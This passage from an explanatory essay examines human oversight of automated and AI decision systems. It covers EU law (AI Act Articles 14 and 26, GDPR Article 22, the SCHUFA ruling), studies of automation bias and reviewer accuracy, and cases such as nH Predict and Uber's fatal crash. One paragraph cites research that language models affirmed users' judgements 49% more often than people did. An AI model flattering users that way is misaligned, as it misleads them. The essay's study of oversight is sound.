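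Formosa and Ryan's case for the self-driving car is less convincing. Their example of a simple moral agent is a car that counts the pedestrians in each lane and, if it must hit someone, swerves towards the smaller number. The car must apply that rule in an instant, but people can spend years arguing about whether to adopt it. A regulator could reject it, or forbid cars from sorting victims by age, long before any crash. Lack of time is therefore a good reason to let a machine carry out a decision, but a much weaker reason to let it choose the principle. Formosa and Ryan leave open whether users, manufacturers or regulators should choose a machine's ethical settings. They also think people may want to keep a human in the loop for weapons designed to kill, where there is often more time.

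## What human oversight is and what the law requires

Human oversight of AI takes several forms. An office might, for example, let a machine approve claims but leave refusals to people. A person is in the loop if she must approve each decision before it takes effect, on the loop if she watches the machine act by itself and can step in, and in command if she decides whether and how the organisation uses the machine at all. A single system can have people in all three positions. The European Commission's expert group on AI used all three terms in its 2019 ethics guidelines.

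### The late claim in the loop, on the loop and in command

Suppose the benefits machine recommends refusing the mother who filed on day 43 because her child was in hospital, and a caseworker in the loop has to approve the refusal. If the caseworker's screen shows only the filing date and the recommendation, she will see 43 days against a limit of 30 and have no reason to object. If it also shows a letter the mother attached, or if the caseworker has time to phone her, she can find out about the hospital stay and approve the claim.

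A supervisor on the loop sees totals rather than individual files. The machine refuses 60 late claims that day, which is about average, and the mother's is one of them. The supervisor will not notice the hospital stay unless something draws her attention to that file, such as an alert for late claims with a document attached. She also needs to see the alert before the letter goes out, or be able to reverse the refusal afterwards.

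The caseworker could have helped the mother but cannot change the form. The head of the office, who is in command, has never heard of the mother, but she may read in a report on appeals that a fifth of the claimants who won had missed the deadline because of a hospital stay. She can then add a field to the form or stop the machine from refusing late claims. Either change helps everyone who later files late for the same reason, but it helps the mother only if the office reopens old cases.

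### Meaningful human control

A caseworker may approve every decision without controlling any of them. Critics of autonomous weapons raised the same worry about soldiers who merely press a button when a computer prompts them, and began to demand "meaningful human control". In 2018, the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined the phrase by two conditions, which they called tracking and tracing.

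Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts around it. The benefits machine fails this condition if officials want to pay late claimants who had good cause. The mother had good cause by the officials' own standards, but the machine would have refused her claim whether or not her child was in hospital.

Tracing requires at least one person who designs or uses the system to understand what it can do and to recognize that others may rightly hold her responsible for its effects. Suppose the office buys a better model, which excuses hospital stays as the officials would want. The supplier then goes out of business, and the officials wrongly believe that the model only counts days. The model satisfies tracking, at least for hospital stays, but it fails tracing because nobody understands it well enough to answer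 for what it does.

Neither condition requires a person to approve each decision, so a well-tested machine could be under meaningful human control with nobody in the loop, as long as an informed official was accountable for it. This is sensible for a lift or a smoke alarm, but it will not satisfy a claimant who wants a person to consider her case, because a machine could meet both conditions without anyone reading her letter.

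### What the overseer needs

The definition of Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven covers the whole system of people and machines. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, concentrate on the overseer. They take the main purpose of oversight to be reducing risk, and argue that an overseer is effective if and only if she meets four conditions:

| Condition | What it requires | A caseworker who fails it |
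|---|---|---|
| Causal power | She can change the system or its effects | She can click "disagree", but the letter has already gone out and nobody reads her clicks |
| Epistemic access | She knows enough about the risk and how to avert it | She can see the filing date but not the hospital letter |
| Self-control | She can choose an action and carry it out | After six hours of nearly identical files, she cannot keep her mind on them |
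| Fitting intentions | She wants to reduce the risk, while giving due weight to other interests | She dislikes foreigners and overturns approvals for people with foreign names |

Sterz and colleagues give similar examples. Someone watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles may find the job so dull that her mind wanders, and a racist overseeing a university admissions system may override it whenever it ranks people of colour highly.

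They argue that the first three conditions are enough to make an overseer morally responsible, so an effective overseer is a morally responsible one who also has fitting intentions. So a caseworker who could see only the filing date was not responsible for failing to excuse the mother, even if she signed the refusal. Whoever designed the caseworker's screen is responsible, or the manager who knew what it left out. This makes it harder for an office to fill a responsibility gap by putting a junior employee's name on the machine's decisions.

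The definition depends heavily on how much knowledge or power is "sufficient". Sterz and colleagues keep the term vague on purpose, because the overseer of a factory robot needs a stop button, while an admissions officer may only need the power to disregard a recommendation. But an office cannot tell from the definition whether its own caseworkers know enough. It would have to give them some wrongful refusals and see how many they caught.

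*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) defines oversight as effective to the extent that it makes harm from the system less likely or less severe. A caseworker with access to every file, full authority and the best intentions could still overturn two good decisions for every bad one. Her oversight would probably be ineffective by this definition, though it might seem to pass the test in the table.

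Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways human oversight can succeed. People can take over when the machine fails or reaches its limits, they can detect its errors, or they can rely on it well enough that person and machine together do better than either alone. An office that only wants someone to process claims when the computer breaks down needs much less from its staff than one that expects them to spot wrongful refusals.

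### Oversight by several people

The caseworker who can help the mother and the manager who can change the form are different people, so oversight often requires passing information between them. Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers. In their hospital example, a radiologist provides real-time oversight by correcting an AI-written report on one patient. A designer provides systemic oversight by watching for a decline in the system's performance over many patients and retraining it. A compliance officer provides compliance oversight and can use patients' reports to demand retraining. At the benefits office, a caseworker who had excused three hospital stays in a month could report the pattern to someone who can change the form.

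Adding people can also weaken oversight. Gaube and colleagues turned their framework into a template for describing who monitors a system and who can intervene, and tried it on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they found that having two official overseers could make responsibility unclear, because each might leave a problem to the other. It is useful to find such a flaw on paper, but the exercise did not test whether the template reduces harm. Gaube and colleagues also accept that real-time oversight may not be feasible when many AI agents interact.

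Banks (2026) argues in *Humans-around-the-loop* that oversight depends more on relationships between people than on one person's relationship with a machine. She draws on research suggesting that professionals develop expertise by working with others. A new caseworker who is unsure whether one afternoon in hospital counts as good cause might ask a colleague, and both might understand the rule better afterwards. But the caseworker may not ask if her screen already shows a confident recommendation. Banks thinks overseers also need good relationships with the system's developers and with the people whose cases they decide.

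This explains something that a list of one overseer's abilities can miss, since a caseworker may learn about the hospital stay only because the mother can reach her by telephone. Banks also claims that AI will make professionals consult each other less, but this is mainly a prediction. She cites a study in which leading language models affirmed users' judgements 49% more often than people did. Such flattery may well make chatbot users less willing to hear criticism, but this concern doesn't apply to a system that only prints "refuse".

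### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The AI Act requires human oversight for systems it classes as high-risk. According to *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), these include systems used in critical areas of education, public administration, hiring, credit scoring and medicine. The Act divides the work between the provider, which develops the system or has it developed, and the deployer, which uses it.

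The consolidated text in the European Commission's *Article 14* requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. The purpose is to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights, and the measures must suit the system's risks, autonomy and context. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

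- understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults and unexpected behaviour
- remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output
- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or bring the system safely to a halt with a stop button or something similar.

This list covers most of what Sterz and colleagues ask for. Being able to override or stop the system gives the overseer causal power, and understanding its limits gives her epistemic access. They find little in the Act that corresponds to fitting intentions, although its penalties give people a reason to comply. They also point out that the list mentions the system's output but never its input. In the case of the late claim, a caseworker can correctly interpret the output "43 days, limit 30, refuse", but to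 help the mother she also needs to know that the form had no question about why the claim was late.

The wording on automation bias is also weak. Providers must enable overseers to "remain aware" of the bias, but people can know about a bias and still have it. Sterz and colleagues find it odd that the article singles out one psychological problem when exhaustion, poor motivation and other biases can also undermine oversight.

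Another provision, the European Commission's *Article 26*, requires deployers to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. A deployer must suspend use and inform the provider and the authorities if it has reason to think that using the system as instructed may put people's health, safety or fundamental rights at more risk than is reasonable and acceptable. For most kinds of high-risk system, a deployer that uses the system to make decisions about people, or to help make them, must also tell those people.

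The Act is stricter about remote biometric identification, the identification of people at a distance by their faces or other bodily features. For example, if a football stadium's camera matches a visitor to a list of banned fans, the stadium may not act on the match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it. The Act's recital 73, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, justifies the rule by the serious consequences of an incorrect match and allows one of the two people to be the system's operator.

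The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum if applying it would be disproportionate under EU or national law. This is a large exception, because a wrong match is especially dangerous when it can lead to an arrest or a deportation. Article 26 provides some protection when the police use such a system to search recordings after the event. They may not make a decision that has an adverse legal effect on someone based solely on the system's output, but they need only some further basis, not two independent checks.

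The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026 for stand-alone systems, such as those used in employment and credit assessment. National Law Review reports that an amendment known as the AI Omnibus took effect six days before that date and postponed them. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives start dates of 2 December 2027 for these systems and 2 August 2028 for high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

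Regulators will then have to decide how to check whether oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments. Regulators can use a checklist to confirm that the caseworker has an override button, but they need an experiment to find out whether she uses it when she should.

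### GDPR Article 22 and the SCHUFA ruling

The original 30-day rule may fall outside the AI Act, because the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by people. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, has no such exclusion. Its Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal effects on them or affects them in a similarly significant way. Refusing someone a benefit would normally have such an effect.

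There are three exceptions. A fully automated decision is allowed if it is necessary for a contract, if the person explicitly consents, or if EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. A benefits office would usually need to rely on a law, and the safeguards would then depend partly on that law.

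Article 22 also makes it harder to fix the form by adding a field for hospital stays. That field would contain health data, which a fully automated decision may use only with the person's explicit consent or under a law that serves a substantial public interest, again with safeguards. The law restricts the use of this information because it could be used to treat the mother badly, even though it is also needed to treat her fairly.

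The word "solely" seems to let an organisation avoid the rule by asking an employee to sign whatever the machine recommends. The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) dealt with a similar problem in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about SCHUFA, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA what data it held about her. The company told her her score and described its methods in broad terms, but kept the factors and their weights secret. It also said that its customers, not SCHUFA, made the decisions.

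The German court hearing her case saw that this could leave her with no explanation. SCHUFA would not have to explain the score because it had made no decision, and the lender could not explain it because the lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it. The court therefore asked the CJEU whether producing the score could itself be an automated decision.

The CJEU ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 of the GDPR if the lender "draws strongly" on the score in deciding whether to offer a contract. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* highlights the court's observation that a poor score leads banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* quotes the court's warning that companies could otherwise get around Article 22 by treating the score as only a preparatory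 step.

Whether a score counts as the decision therefore depends on what people do with it. If one bank rejects everyone who scores below 50, and another regularly lends to such people after looking at their payslips, the same score may be an automated decision at the first bank but not at the second. MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* reports that the CJEU sent the case back to the German court to establish, among other things, how much OQ's score had mattered. The ruling does not specify how often a lender must depart from the scores before it stops drawing strongly on them.

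A separate company produced the score in that case, so the ruling does not directly settle what happens when a benefits office uses its own machine. But the reasoning suggests that a caseworker's signature would make little difference if she approved almost every refusal the machine recommended. Article 22 is more demanding than Article 14 in this respect, because a provider can comply with much of Article 14 by giving the overseer the ability to disagree, whereas under the SCHUFA ruling it matters how much weight people actually give to the machine's output.

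### Resolution 63/15 of the Human Rights Council

Outside Europe, the language is much more general. On 6 October 2026, the UN Human Rights Council adopted Resolution 63/15, its first detailed resolution devoted entirely to AI and human rights. Yuval Shany describes it in the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Towards a global AI human rights law?*. The preamble states that human dignity and agency should remain central to how people design, use and govern AI. It also calls for "meaningful human oversight", along with transparency, accountability and access to effective remedies.

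The Council adopted the resolution without a vote, so no state formally opposed this wording. But Council resolutions do not bind states as a treaty would, and the list does not define meaningful oversight. Governments could endorse the list whether they wanted a caseworker to read every file or only an annual audit. Shany welcomes the resolution but thinks it falls short in several ways.

### What oversight is for

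Under these laws and definitions, oversight should make decisions more accurate, protect the rights of the people affected, ensure that someone is accountable, and make it legitimate to use the machine at all. Corrêa, Garsia and Elbi (2025), in *Better together?*, discuss similar aims under the heading of fairness, and add empathy. In their example, a teacher talks to a student with poor marks and learns that he has a learning disability or has to look after his siblings. She can then give him more time or find him a tutor, which a system that applied the same standards to everyone would not do. They conclude that the AI Act only partly provides for these aims, for instance because it lacks rules on how organisations should arrange oversight and how long it should last.

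A design that serves one purpose well may do little for another. Suppose again that the benefits machine wrongly refuses 100 claimants a year. The office could have auditors check a sample of files each month and get the supplier to retrain the model on the mistakes they find. If this cut wrongful refusals to 60, the decisions would be more accurate, but those 60 people would still have no way to challenge them. Letting claimants appeal to a caseworker would protect their rights better. But if only 20 of the original 100 appealed, and all of them won, 80 people would still go without their money, 20 more than with the audits.

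Accountability can conflict with accuracy. An office might require caseworkers to write a report justifying each decision to override the machine. Sterz and colleagues warn that overseers who doubt they could give a good explanation may leave a wrong output alone. A caseworker who feels sure the mother is telling the truth, but has no hospital letter to attach, could find it safer to approve the refusal. The office could reduce this pressure by asking caseworkers to give reasons for refusals too.

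Legitimacy depends more on who authorised the machine and on what terms. A parliament could debate the 30-day rule, publish it and vote to let a computer apply it. Claimants would then know who chose the rule and how to campaign against it, but the computer would still reject the mother's claim. Alternatively, a supplier could improve the model until it handled hospital stays perfectly. The mother would then get her money, but no public body would have authorised the change.

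## Whether human overseers catch the machine's mistakes

An office that puts a caseworker in the loop relies on her to notice when the machine is wrong. Suppose the machine recommends refusing the mother who filed on day 43, but this time the caseworker can also see the hospital letter on her screen. She has the information and authority to approve the claim, but she still has to open the letter, trust it over the recommendation and be willing to disagree. Psychologists have studied people in similar positions for decades, at first mainly in aircraft cockpits, and have found several reasons why these people miss errors.

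### Why reviewers miss errors

*The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) describes two kinds of error caused by automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. In an error of commission, a person follows the machine's advice although it is wrong and other evidence contradicts it. The caseworker makes this error if she reads the hospital letter but refuses the claim because the screen shows "refuse". In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning. The caseworker makes this error if the machine raises no alert about a forged letter and she pays the claim without looking at the letter.

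The clearest estimate of the effect in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, comes from an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues. They asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms and gave them suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the product's credibility, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong.

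| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even very experienced radiologists misread most of the mammograms when the suggestion was wrong. The researchers made up the suggestions, so the figures show how people respond to advice they think comes from AI and may not hold for a real product in a clinic.

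A real product would probably make fewer errors, which may make each one harder to catch. The American health research agency AHRQ warns that clinicians may become less vigilant if an AI system rarely makes mistakes. In 2005, Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues asked volunteers to search cluttered images for a tool. They missed 7% of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30% when only one image in a hundred did. A caseworker who has agreed with the machine 99 times in a row may be similarly prone to miss an error in the mother's file.

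People may also lose the skill they need to check the machine. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish clinics where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. In examinations without the AI, the share of patients in whom doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% before the clinics introduced it to 22.4% afterwards. The study did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so something else, such as a change in the mix of patients, may explain the fall. But it is some of the first evidence from ordinary practice for a concern previously based mainly on analogy with pilots.

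Reviewers often have too little time as well. In 2023, ProPublica reported that doctors at Cigna, an American health insurer, had refused more than 300,000 payment requests over two months with the help of a system that matched treatments to approved diagnoses. The doctors spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request, too little time for even a skilled and well-meaning reviewer to read a hospital letter. Cigna called the report biased and incomplete.

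Finally, a reviewer may have reasons to agree with the machine even when she thinks it is wrong. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports experiments in which mock jurors decided whether a radiologist was liable for missing a disease. When AI had flagged the disease and the radiologist had disagreed, jurors sided with the patient 72.9% of the time for a brain bleed and 78.7% of the time for lung cancer. They did so less often when the AI had also missed the disease. Telling jurors how often the AI made mistakes reduced the share who ruled against the doctor, but a cautious radiologist may still order a scan she considers unnecessary. A caseworker who approves a claim that the machine has flagged as fraudulent takes a similar risk.

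### Physicians and a failing AI

Most of these problems could affect anyone who uses AI advice. *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics* (Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to testing oversight, because it examines whether people notice that a machine has stopped working properly. In the study, 48 participants classified 40 recordings of heart sounds as normal or abnormal, with an AI recommendation for each. The researchers told them that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but had edited the recommendations so that 90% were correct in the first ten recordings, 60% in the next ten, 50% in the third ten and none in the last ten. In the last ten, the picture of the sound on the screen also came from a different recording, which should have been a further sign that something was wrong.

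The participants' accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. The AI was always wrong in the last block and there were only two possible answers, so 58% accuracy means that participants followed the AI 42% of the time. Afterwards, only six of the 48 participants mentioned without prompting that the AI had become less reliable. When the researchers asked directly about changes in the system, 18 said they had noticed.

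Half the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the AI's recommendation, and could then change their answer. Researchers call this cognitive forcing and hope it will stop people from anchoring on the machine's answer. In the last block, the participants who judged first were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the recommendation first. With 24 people in each group and large differences between individuals, that gap could be due to chance, but there was no sign of the improvement the researchers had predicted.

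Participants who judged before seeing the AI's recommendation remained about as accurate in their first answers throughout the experiment, but they became less confident in those answers. Their confidence fell sooner than their trust in the AI did. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that when the AI kept disagreeing with them, participants doubted themselves instead of the AI. A caseworker who begins to doubt her own sense of what counts as good cause may likewise give up a correct judgement.

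Schlicker and colleagues propose two standards for successful oversight: the person and machine together should do better than the machine alone, or at least no worse than the person alone. In the block where the AI worked well, it was right 90% of the time, but participants using it scored 81%, so they failed the first standard. They failed the second in the other three blocks, where they would have done better without the AI.

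The experiment has important limits. Eighteen of the 48 participants described as physicians were final-year medical students, although experience made no difference to the results. Participants could not examine a patient or ask about symptoms. The AI also got worse much faster than most real systems would, which should have made the problem easier to notice. On the other hand, participants never found out when they got an answer wrong, whereas doctors sometimes learn what happened to their patients.

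Seeing the results of their decisions may not be enough for overseers to catch an AI's mistakes either. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) had physicians treat fictitious patients whom an AI system had wrongly classed as highly or barely sensitive to a medicine. The physicians saw the result of each treatment, so they had the evidence to work out that all the patients were equally sensitive, but they struggled to do so.

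### Whether people and machines do better together

In 2024, Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone combined the results of 106 experiments that compared people, AI systems, and the two working together. On average, people did better with AI than without it, but the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by about a quarter of a standard deviation. The losses were concentrated in decision-making tasks, and results were better in tasks that involved creating something, such as writing text. Combining the two tended to help when people were better than the AI, and to make the results worse when the AI was better.

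The experiments in that analysis date from 2020 to 2023, before most of today's systems, but later results look similar. *AI is neither poison nor panacea for doctors*, a hospital physician's column in the Hindustan Times, cites an analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians with AI did seven percentage points better than clinicians alone. Fewer than half the teams outperformed both the clinicians alone and the AI alone.

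Some arrangements do much better than the average. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, AI sorted mammograms by risk. Usually, one radiologist read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones. In results published in 2025, this approach found 29% more cancers than the usual practice of having two radiologists read every mammogram, while reducing the radiologists' reading by 44%. The radiologists still made the decisions, but the AI helped direct their attention to the women most likely to need it. A benefits office could likewise spend less time on routine claims and have two caseworkers read any refusal that came with a letter.

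### The arithmetic of review

A reviewer can catch most of the machine's errors and still make the decisions worse overall. Suppose the benefits machine makes 10,000 decisions and 2% of them are wrong. Caseworkers review them all, catch 60% of the errors, and wrongly overturn 3% of the correct decisions:

- The machine makes 200 errors and 9,800 correct decisions.
- The caseworkers correct 120 errors, which leaves 80.
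- They overturn 294 correct decisions.
- The total number of errors is now 80 + 294 = 374.

The review has almost doubled the number of errors, although the caseworkers caught most of the machine's mistakes and agreed with 97% of its correct decisions. To break even, they could wrongly overturn only 120 of the 9,800 correct decisions, or about 1.2%. More generally, if e is the machine's error rate and c is the share of errors that reviewers catch, the break-even rate of wrongful overturning is:

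f = c × e / (1 − e)

The better the machine, the harder it is for reviewers to improve on it:

| Machine's error rate | Errors in 10,000 decisions | Errors caught at 60% | Break-even rate of wrongful overturning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1,000 | 600 | 6.7% |
| 2% | 200 | 120 | 1.2% |
| 0.5% | 50 | 30 | 0.3% |

Counting errors treats them all as equally bad, which they may not be. Suppose all 10,000 decisions were refusals. The review would then have reduced the number of people wrongly refused from 200 to 80, but it would also have led the office to pay 294 people who did not qualify. If wrongly refusing someone is more than about two and a half times as bad as wrongly paying someone (294 divided by 120), the review was worth having even though it increased the number of errors. An office therefore needs to know what kinds of mistakes its reviewers make, as well as how many.

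### Whether overseers prevent discrimination

Legislators often expect human overseers to protect people from biased machines. Researchers at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested this in an experiment published in 2025 with 1,400 professionals in human resources and banking from Germany and Italy. The professionals made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from one of two AI systems, one that discriminated and one designed to be fair. They were equally likely to follow either system, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. Those who used the fair system made choices that were less biased by gender, but their own prejudices still influenced their decisions. In interviews, participants tended to put their company's interests before fairness.

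In *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025), Kyra Wilson and colleagues had 528 people choose between job candidates of different races. Without AI, or with AI that favoured no race, people chose candidates of each race at equal rates. When the AI favoured one race, they chose candidates of that race up to 90% of the time.

Overseers can also add their own bias. Green cites studies of American courts that use algorithms to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend or miss a hearing. Judges often treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same score, so introducing the scores widened racial differences in pretrial detention.

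Discrimination is hard for overseers to catch partly because it may not be visible in a single case. A caseworker who sees the machine refuse a woman with a foreign name cannot tell from her file whether it would have approved the same claim from someone else. Someone who compares thousands of decisions could find the pattern, but would still need a standard of fairness. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out that the overseer of a hiring system may not be bound by the provider's statistical measure of fairness, because EU discrimination law depends more on context and on judges' intuitions. This makes it hard to say what an unbiased overseer would have decided, and therefore whether automation bias affected a real overseer's decision.

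### When overseers did catch errors

Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, uses an algorithm to help staff decide which reports of child abuse or neglect to investigate. The algorithm predicts how likely the authorities are to remove a child from home within two years. For a time, a technical fault caused it to display some wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues later worked out what the scores should have been and compared them with staff's decisions. Staff were less likely to follow the algorithm when the score was wrong, even though overriding some recommendations required a supervisor's approval.

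The staff did not know about the fault, but they had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, so they knew things that the score left out or got wrong. The participants in the heart-sound experiment had only the same recording that the AI had supposedly analysed. This suggests that an overseer is most useful when she has evidence of her own, as a caseworker does after phoning the mother.

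A Soviet duty officer also depended on outside knowledge in September 1983, when an early-warning system reported that the United States had launched five missiles. The officer, Stanislav Petrov, knew the system was new and reasoned that a real attack would involve far more missiles, so he reported a false alarm. He was right, but he later put his chances of being right at about even, which makes his success poor evidence that overseers can be relied on.

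### Green's case against oversight policies

Ben Green surveyed 41 laws, bills, guidance documents and manuals that dealt with human oversight of government algorithms. Twenty restricted decisions made "solely" by machines, as Article 22 of the GDPR does. Fourteen emphasised that officials keep their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful". Green argues that these policies have two flaws.

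The first flaw is that people cannot reliably provide the oversight the policies require. An agency can get round a ban on solely automated decisions with a token signature. Officials who do use their discretion often use it badly. For example, American judges frequently overrode recommendations to release defendants, which led to more detention. Policies for meaningful oversight usually call for officials to understand the algorithm, but explanations can make people trust it more even when it is wrong. Green also sees a contradiction in the task. Agencies adopt algorithms because they predict better than staff do, then ask the same staff to check the predictions, which is harder than making them.

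The second flaw is that the promise of oversight makes bad systems seem acceptable. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider a risk score called COMPAS in sentencing, partly because judges could exercise discretion. The court upheld Eric Loomis's sentence because the lower court would have imposed the same one without the score. Green objects that there is no reason to show judges a score that is not allowed to change any sentence, and that if it is allowed to, their discretion does not remove the worry that the score is wrong or biased.

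Green would replace this reliance on individual overseers with what he calls institutional oversight. Before using an algorithm for important decisions, an agency would have to explain in writing why it is appropriate. He would ban some uses outright, such as facial recognition by the police. For others, the agency would consider how much discretion the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is. If it wanted people to oversee the algorithm, it would first have to show by experiment that they could. The public or an elected body would then have to approve the plan, as the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, does for surveillance technology.

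Under this proposal, the benefits office could probably automate counting days, which needs no discretion. A machine that decides what counts as good cause would be harder to justify, and promising that a caseworker would check its decisions would not be enough.

A defender of oversight can reply that even imperfect review gives people a hearing. A caseworker who misses 40% of the machine's errors is still someone the mother can tell about the hospital. No test or vote before the machine's launch can account for a reason nobody had thought of. The mother may also have a right to put her case to someone, even if hearings don't make decisions more accurate on average. Green could answer that a hearing is worth little if the person conducting it defers to the machine, and that a right to ask for review mainly helps people who know about it and can wait for the result.

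The evidence supports Green's demand that agencies test oversight instead of assuming it works, but it gives less support to his general pessimism. Much of his evidence concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will reoffend, for which a formula often beats a person. The mother's claim depends on a fact that the machine may not have, as with the family's circumstances in Allegheny County. Green mentions the Allegheny result only briefly. His proposal is compatible with a right to a hearing, since a public body could approve the machine on condition that a caseworker who has not seen its recommendation decides every appeal.

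### The moral crumple zone

Human oversight can protect an organisation from blame even when it fails to protect the public. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish argues that when a complex automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had little control over what happened. The operator then protects the system and its makers, as a car's crumple zone protects the driver by absorbing the force of a crash. A moral crumple zone puts too much blame on one person, whereas in a responsibility gap nobody can fairly be blamed.

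One of Elish's examples is Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009, killing 228 people. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot disconnected, and the pilots lost control of a plane that could still fly. Much of the commentary blamed the pilots. Elish emphasises that automation had left them with little practice at flying by hand in such conditions, then returned control to them when those conditions arose.

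In 2018, a self-driving Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Arizona. The safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez, had been looking at her phone. Federal investigators found that her inattention was the immediate cause, but they also criticised Uber for supervising its drivers poorly and doing too little about complacency. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. Vasquez pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. She did neglect her job, so some of the blame was fair. But Uber had asked her to watch a machine for hours in case it failed, a task that decades of research suggested people do badly.

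Green describes the same pattern after police in Detroit arrested a Black man because of a false facial recognition match. The companies behind the system blamed the officers, and the police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work. An officer who trusted the match made a mistake, but the chief had chosen to use a system that he knew, and had admitted, was wrong 96% of the time.

### nH Predict

A lawsuit over an algorithm called nH Predict raises the question of who really decides when an organisation says that people do. naviHealth, a subsidiary of the American insurer UnitedHealth, used the algorithm to estimate how long older patients would need care in a nursing home or rehabilitation centre after leaving hospital. In November 2023, the families of two patients who had died sued UnitedHealth in a federal court in Minnesota. One of the patients, Gene Lokken, was 91 when he broke his leg and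 ankle. The insurer stopped paying for his nursing care after a few weeks, and his family paid for it for about a year, until he died.

The families allege that UnitedHealth relied on nH Predict in place of doctors' judgement. They also allege that about 90% of appeals against refusals succeed, which they treat as the algorithm's error rate, and that only about 0.2% of patients appeal. UnitedHealth denies that the algorithm makes coverage decisions. It says nH Predict is a guide to the care a patient may need, and that medical directors decide according to Medicare's rules.

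The 90% figure covers only refusals that were appealed, so it does not establish the algorithm's error rate. By the families' figures, 100,000 refusals would lead to about 200 appeals, of which 180 would succeed. Nobody would have appealed the other 99,800, and people with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal. But if UnitedHealth is right that a doctor made each decision, doctors would have approved all 180 refusals that were later reversed.

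The most relevant evidence about oversight comes from journalists. Casey Ross and Bob Herman of the health news site STAT reported in 2023, from internal documents and interviews with former employees, that managers had set a target for staff to keep patients' stays within 1% of the length the algorithm predicted. Employees who missed the target risked discipline or dismissal. If that is accurate, a predicted stay of 20 days would leave an employee less than five hours of leeway in either direction, and so little practical power to disagree with the algorithm.

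In February 2025, the judge dismissed most of the families' claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but allowed the claims for breach of contract and breach of the duty of good faith to continue. He did not rule on whether the allegations were true. A Senate subcommittee had found that UnitedHealth's refusal rate for care after a hospital stay rose from 10.9% in 2020 to 22.7% in 2022. This does not show that nH Predict caused the rise, or that the additional refusals were wrong.

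### Attempts to improve oversight

The simplest remedy for automation bias is to warn overseers about it, as Article 14 of the AI Act in effect requires, but according to Green, the bias persists even after training and explicit instructions to check the machine. The medical newsletter AI-Rx describes a more recent trial in which physicians who had taken a course in AI literacy diagnosed six cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. Those whose suggestions contained deliberate errors in three cases scored 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for those who received correct suggestions. The newsletter attributes the difference to AI exposure, but both groups had access to ChatGPT's suggestions. The trial shows that training did not protect physicians from bad advice, but not whether they would have done better without advice.

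Making people judge a case before seeing the machine's advice has had mixed results. Green considered it promising, and Zana Buçinca and colleagues found in a 2021 experiment that cognitive forcing made people rely less on wrong advice. The heart-sound experiment showed no benefit. The method may still help preserve skill, as Schlicker and colleagues suggest, because a caseworker who has to reach her own conclusion about each claim keeps practising.

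Other researchers have tried to train overseers' moral judgement. In *Exploring Moral Exercises for Human Oversight of AI systems*, Crafa and Scantamburlo (2025) describe structured discussions inspired by how early monastic communities made decisions. They held three in 2024, with 13 employees of an Italian digital services company, 20 participants at a research workshop and 15 university students. Participants considered an AI system, wrote down a risk or a recommendation, and read it aloud in a circle while the others took notes. Each then picked one of the others' recommendations that seemed important.

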